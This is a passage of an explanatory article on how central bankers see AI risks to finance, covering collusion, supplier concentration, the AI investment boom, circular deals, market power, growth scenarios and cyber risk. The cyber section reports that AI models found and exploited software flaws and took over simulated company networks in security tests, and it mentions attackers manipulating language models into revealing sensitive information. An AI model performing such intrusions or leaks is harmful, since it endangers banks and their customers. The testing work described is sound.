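Collusion and herding are easy to confuse because firms act together in both, but Anand and colleagues distinguish them by who gains. Colluding algorithms profit at the expense of their customers, while the Q-learning investors all rushed to withdraw and ended up worse off. Collusion can also continue in calm markets, so a supervisor watching for crashes could miss it. Zhang said traditional regulation may struggle with such collusion, which supports Carstens's call for bank supervisors to work with competition authorities.

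### When a supplier fails

The supplier risk depends on fewer assumptions than the herding risk, and something very similar has already happened. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The central bank of the Philippines had to find out how the outage had affected the institutions it supervises, according to Bernardo (2024). A fault at an AI supplier could reach its customers in the same way, although no AI model failed in this case.

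The ECB study found that shared AI technology can expose institutions to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, EconoTimes reports. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that relying heavily on a few outside providers amplifies operational risk. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, gave a similar warning about generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*. Germany's regulator told firms that the problem is at least as challenging as their existing dependence on cloud services.

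The damage depends on what a bank uses the model for and how quickly it can switch. Staff can write letters themselves for a day if the AI that drafts them fails, but a bank that uses AI to screen payments for fraud may have to choose within minutes between stopping payments and letting them through unchecked. A price rise does harm more slowly, but it is also worst when switching is difficult. The ECB study called for stronger oversight of critical providers and better data on who uses AI. Without that data, supervisors cannot tell how many banks would be in trouble if one provider failed.

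Zhang told central banks that building models in-house gives them more control but costs more than using outside models. Commercial banks face the same trade-off.

An institution that runs its own AI models may still depend on outside suppliers. In Hong Kong, Zhang pointed out that AI systems depend on specialised hardware, cloud services, outside data and pretrained models, many of which come from a few providers. A bank that runs a freely available model on its own computers avoids price rises and outages at the developer, but it is no safer from herding if its competitors run the same model. To reduce that risk, institutions need models that differ in their data or decision rules, regardless of who owns them.

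A central bank that uses the same model as the banks it supervises may overlook the same mistakes they do.

### Black boxes and accountability

A bank that cannot see how a model reaches its answers will find it hard to judge whether the model would behave like its competitors' models in a crisis. Zhang called many AI models "black boxes", especially proprietary ones, and said this makes them difficult to use for decisions on monetary policy or financial stability. An analysis of model rules that nocash.ro reposted found that existing requirements for documentation, validation and independent review would be hard to meet with complex AI models, and even harder if the models came from third parties.

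Supervisors generally hold a bank responsible for work that it outsources, even if the vendor is at fault, which partly answers Carstens's question about who is accountable. It does not settle who bears the loss. The bank may be unable to recover its costs from the vendor if the contract limits the vendor's liability, or if nobody can establish whether the fault lay in the model, the training data or how the bank used the model.

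Skingsley wanted to keep interest rate decisions away from AI for a similar reason. She told Reuters, "We like to hold humans accountable," and could not see a future in which AI set rates (Jones, 2024, *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says*). She treated forecasting differently. The Innovation Hub had taken up tools for monetary policy because central banks kept asking for them, mainly for forecasting, she said in Central Banking's interview *Cecilia Skingsley on monetary policy tech and a unified ledger*, which also covered AI's "black box problem". Officials can compare a forecast with the actual figures a few months later, even if they cannot see how the model produced it. But if they rely on that forecast to set rates, they still have to explain the decision to the public.

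## Pablo Hernández de Cos in 2026: the investment boom, market power and cyber attacks

Carstens, Skingsley and Zhang worried mostly about how banks and funds use AI. In 2026 Hernández de Cos warned that the companies building AI may be spending and borrowing too much, which could hurt even banks that do not use it. He made this argument in Basel in June and developed it in Mumbai in September, where he also discussed the market power of the largest AI firms and AI's role in cyber attacks.

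### How much the AI firms are spending

Hernández de Cos said in Mumbai that the five largest technology companies would spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of the BIS's Annual Economic Report, which he presented in Basel, names the five biggest US "hyperscalers", or very large cloud computing companies, as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. By some estimates, AI investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025, so a sudden stop in that investment would affect the whole economy.

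Hernández de Cos said the industry expects global AI investment to rise from about $500 billion today to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030, but it is unclear whether the 2030 figure is annual or cumulative. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures, appears to give them as annual spending. However, a chart in the BIS chapter attributes a forecast of the same size to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and plots it as total spending from 2025 to 2030. If the figure is annual, investment would grow six- to eightfold, whereas a six-year total would average $500–670 billion a year, not much more than today. Nvidia sells chips for AI, so Huang has an interest in a high forecast.

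### Why competition can lead to overspending

Hernández de Cos called the spending an "arms race". Each firm believes only a few will survive, so it keeps investing for fear of losing the market to a rival. BIS economists study this with a contest model, and a simpler textbook version shows how it works.

Suppose n firms compete for a market worth V, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. If firm i spends x and all the firms together spend X, its profit is

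V · x/X − x.

When n firms compete for a market worth V and each chooses its best response to the others, they spend V(n − 1)/n in total. For a market worth 100, two firms spend 50 between them and five firms spend 80. Each of the five then spends 16 to earn 20, a profit of 4. If one firm alone halved its spending, its profit would fall to about 3, so none of them gains by cutting back. If the market turns out to be worth only 50, the five lose 30 between them, because they have already bought the chips.

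The BIS model adds debt and AI firms' investments in one another. In its bad scenario, AI delivers half the expected productivity and some of the financing unwinds. The sector's surplus shrinks as spending rises, and can turn negative. However, the model covers only the AI firms' gains and losses. Customers may get cheap computing from an overbuilt network, so society as a whole may not lose even if the firms do.

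### Debt and private credit

Hernández de Cos (2026) told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in April, in *Global economic outlook, financial stability risks, stablecoins and central bank independence*, that AI firms at first relied mainly on internal funds. They now depend increasingly on outside money, often private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Firms that overspend borrowed money can bring down their lenders as well as disappoint their shareholders. Hernández de Cos called private credit "very opaque" and said trouble at one important AI company could spread through the whole supply chain.

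Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues report that AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, about 8% of all bonds issued by non-financial companies, up from $79 billion and about 4% in 2023. Private credit funds had lent them $200 billion by 2025, about 8% of all private credit, up from almost nothing in 2016.

Earlier in the year, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) had been calmer, judging in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate". They also noted that share prices reflected far more optimism about AI firms than the pricing of the firms' debt did. Part of that gap is normal, since shareholders profit if AI succeeds spectacularly, while lenders only get their money back with interest. But the gap also means that share prices have further to fall if earnings disappoint.

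### A circular deal, step by step

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in its own customer. The BIS describes the general pattern, which a deal with invented numbers can illustrate:

1. A chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab.
2. In return, the lab promises to buy $30 billion of chips over three years.
3. In the first year the lab spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in revenue and $7 billion in profit.
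4. The remaining orders push up the chip maker's share price, and its backing helps the lab raise money from other investors.
5. The lab has to find the other $20 billion from customers, lenders or new shareholders. If it can't, the chip maker loses the sales just as its shares in the lab lose value.

After the first year, the chip maker has in effect swapped chips that cost it $3 billion for a stake in the lab. The $10 billion sale is poor evidence of demand for AI, because the lab bought the chips with the chip maker's money. The stake may still be a good investment, the lab has chips it can use, and suppliers in many industries help customers pay.

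Other arrangements are also opaque. Outside companies build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses, and borrowers may pledge the same asset to more than one lender. The BIS found that circular deals and such leases together account for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue. It compiled its figures from company announcements, regulatory filings and press reports, and they include announced commitments that firms may never carry out.

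### From disappointed investors to weaker consumption

If hyperscalers cut their spending, the firms that build and equip data centres would lose revenue and might default on their loans. Lenders could then become more cautious with all borrowers, including smaller companies that rely on private credit and have nothing to do with AI.

Falling share prices also make households poorer, so they spend less. If prices fall by a fifth, a household with shares worth twice its annual income loses 40% of a year's income, compared with 20% if its shares are worth one year's income. In the United States, the value of households' shares relative to their income has more than doubled since 2010. AI firms' share of the US stock market rose from 24% to 40% between 2022 and 2025. US companies make up about 64% of a leading global share index, so foreign investors would lose money too.

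On these figures, share prices are the larger danger, because AI firms account for far more of the US stock market than of the bond or private credit markets. The debt could still do more harm than its size suggests, because nobody knows exactly how much banks and insurers have at stake in the private credit funds.

Central banks might have to step in if markets seized up. Hernández de Cos (2026) gave the speech *The role of central banks in managing financial crises* on 5 October at a Vienna conference held by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance. According to Stenlund (2026), in *Banktoppens varning*, he warned that high public debt and changes in financial markets could make central banks' work harder and more controversial. An AI bust would therefore come at a bad time, although the warning applies to crises of any kind.

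### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

Hernández de Cos cited four earlier booms to show that investors can lose heavily even on a useful technology: US canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. Each attracted more capital than its returns could justify, and the correction hurt the wider economy.

These four cases show that a bust is possible, but not how likely one is, because the BIS chart includes only booms that ended badly. It would look the same if six other technologies had attracted as much capital without a crash. Cloud computing, for example, attracted heavy investment in the 2010s without causing a recession, though on a smaller scale. The economic damage in the four cases also had other causes, such as the bank failures and monetary policy mistakes that contributed a great deal to the depression after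 the 1920s boom.

Another weakness of the chart in Hernández de Cos's Basel speech is that its measures of investment differ in scope. It shows investment in the whole British economy for the railway mania and all private fixed investment in the United States for the 1920s, but only the hyperscalers' capital spending for AI. Investment by a few fast-growing firms can triple much more easily than investment by a whole country, so the chart makes the AI boom look steeper by comparison than it is.

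Revenue is a better test of the investment boom than history. If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years, it has to bring in $200 billion a year to recover its cost, before electricity and wages. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues note that strong earnings have supported the rise in AI firms' share prices, but according to the BIS, the five hyperscalers' spending commitments are outpacing their earnings. The share prices of the largest companies also often imply faster long-term earnings growth than even some technology firms have achieved in their short lives, and such growth becomes harder to sustain as a firm matures.

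ECB official Cornelia Holthausen also said in November that rapid advances in AI pose several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

### Why a few firms dominate

The firms have reason to race because the winners may keep the market for a long time. In Mumbai, Hernández de Cos divided the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers can adapt) and applications. Most of the chain has high fixed costs and large economies of scale and scope.

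Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 a year to run for each customer. With q customers, the average cost in the first year is

$1 billion/q + $1.

A firm with 10 million customers has to charge $101 each to break even, while one with a billion customers has to charge only $2. Because of this economy of scale, the smaller firm can't match that price even if its model is just as good. An economy of scope arises when one asset supports several products. For example, a company can use its data centres to rent out computing, train its own models and run its own applications.

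The largest firms are based in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Hernández de Cos noted that the US and Chinese ones are unusually broad, working across several layers. A country can gain from its place in the chain even if most of its firms do not. In South Korea, five firms earned about 43% of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Countries that import the equipment have paid more for it.

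Smaller economies have to decide how much AI to build themselves. If ten countries each spend $1 billion on similar models, $9 billion of the total adds little new capability. The spending does give each country more independence, which is valuable if a foreign supplier raises its prices or a foreign government cuts off access. Hernández de Cos suggested that many smaller economies concentrate on applications for local needs, models adapted to local languages, and specialised data.

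This would avoid much of the waste but leave most of the dependence, since an Indian-language application that runs on an American model in an American cloud stops working when either the model or the cloud does. A country that wants resilience at a reasonable cost might therefore pay for its own capacity only where an interruption would be intolerable, such as in payments.

An economy also needs skills, infrastructure and suitable industries to use an AI model. BIS research on 56 economies and 16 industries found that industries more exposed to AI grow faster in economies that are better prepared for it. Advanced economies are better prepared on average, but the differences among emerging economies are wider than the average gap between the two groups.

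### Three paths for growth and interest rates

The BIS chapter compares a continuation of today's growth, about 2% a year, with three other paths, which Hernández de Cos presented in Mumbai:

| Scenario | Growth | r-star | Pressure on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded productivity boost | Higher by a constant amount | Rises | Up |
| Transformative AI | Accelerates as AI improves itself | Rises | Up |
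| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its level before AI | Up, then down |

Under a bounded boost, annual growth might rise from 2% to 3% and stay there, so the economy would double in about 23 years instead of 35. Under transformative AI, each doubling takes less time than the last, while workers' share of income falls towards zero. In both cases new capital becomes more productive, so firms want to borrow more and r-star rises. If the central bank doesn't raise its policy rate to match, inflation picks up.

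The demand bottleneck starts the same way. But as AI replaces workers, income moves to the owners of capital, who spend less of it on goods and services and invest more of it in AI. Eventually firms see too few customers to justify further automation. Investment weakens, and r-star and inflation fall.

This scenario depends heavily on who spends the new income. Displaced workers can keep spending if they find other jobs, or if the government replaces their income with taxes on AI profits, so Hernández de Cos overstated the problem when he said every displaced worker is "also a lost consumer". There is some early evidence of displacement, but the effect is much too small to cause a national shortage of customers. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues report that employment in US industries highly exposed to AI grew about 0.8 percentage points less than in other industries over two years.

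R-star rises at first on all three paths, which is the hardest problem for a central bank. Even after several years of strong growth, it would not know whether to expect permanently higher rates or a reversal. Hernández de Cos wants strategies that work across a wide range of outcomes, while Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues suggest moving gradually and following the data. Gradual steps limit the harm from a wrong guess, but they are slow if the bottleneck arrives suddenly.

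Economists disagree about whether explosive growth is possible. The BIS chapter cites Jones and Tonetti, who argue that the slowest-improving task can hold back the rest. If a firm automates design and manufacturing but still waits a year for a building permit, faster design adds little. The chapter also cites Trammell and Korinek, who judged in 2023 that economies still faced this kind of limit. They wrote before AI began to settle open research problems, so their judgement is weak evidence about how long the limit will last.

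Hernández de Cos discussed self-improving AI only in terms of growth, income and interest rates. In Mumbai, in Basel and in the Nikkei interview, he didn't address whether people could lose control of such a system, and the BIS chapter's analysis of the scenario doesn't either. This omission also affects the economics, because the model divides households into workers and owners of capital and so assumes that people still own the AI and receive what it earns. Its forecast of a higher r-star holds only if they do.

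### Does AI favour attackers?

In 2024 Shin presented AI's effect on cyber risk as fairly balanced. AI could improve familiar attacks such as phishing, and attackers could manipulate language models into revealing sensitive information, but defenders could use AI as well. He cited a January 2024 survey of 32 central bank cyber experts, most of whom rated AI as effective or moderately effective at identifying and responding to threats, compared with traditional methods.

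Hernández de Cos was more pessimistic in Mumbai. He said AI may tilt the balance towards attackers, who need to find only one vulnerability while defenders have to protect the entire system. His view is compatible with the survey results, which covered only whether AI improves on older defences, because AI could do that and still help attackers more.

His source was *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin. He had commented on it before publication, but the views in it are the authors' own. The title refers to Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 that can find and exploit software flaws. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos solved 68.6% of expert-level tasks, which require a model to find and exploit a planted flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% a few weeks later. Both models also took over an entire simulated company network in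 some attempts.

AI is well suited to cyber attacks because each step produces an error message or log that shows the model whether the step worked. Attempting a full attack costs about $5,000–10,000 in computing with Mythos and $50–100 with some cheaper models. A cheaper model that usually fails, however, may cost more per successful attack.

If a bank has 100 possible weak points and secures each with 99% reliability, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% reliability, that chance rises to about 90%, so better defensive tools can remove much of the bank's disadvantage.

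One weakness is also rarely enough to do serious damage. The attacker still has to steal passwords, gain wider access and avoid detection, and the simulated takeover took 32 steps. An attack with ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time works only about 11% of the time, and the defender can stop it at any step. Cheap AI weakens this protection by letting attackers try repeatedly. The bulletin's wording, that an attacker needs one viable *route* in, is therefore more accurate than "one vulnerability".

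The bulletin's data don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Mythos was announced, which suggests that defenders were using the new tools. Reports of critical software flaws reached almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, up from 10 a day in 2022–25. This increase could mean that the danger has grown or that people are finding and repairing old flaws.

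There is less evidence from real attacks. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues report that the number of known data breaches jumped in 2025 and that automated breaches became more common. Their figures end before the announcement of Mythos, and they include little information about the tools attackers used, because attackers don't report their methods.

The bulletin therefore supports Hernández de Cos on costs, but it doesn't establish that attackers now have a decisive advantage. That depends largely on whether defenders can keep repairing every important system quickly, which is the burden he described. A large bank can probably afford to do this, but a small one that relies on old software and outside suppliers may not be able to.

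Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues therefore want defenders to get the most capable models before attackers do. They also see a reason for public coordination, because banks left to themselves will search too little for flaws in widely used software. A bank that finds one pays for the search, but every other user shares the benefit.
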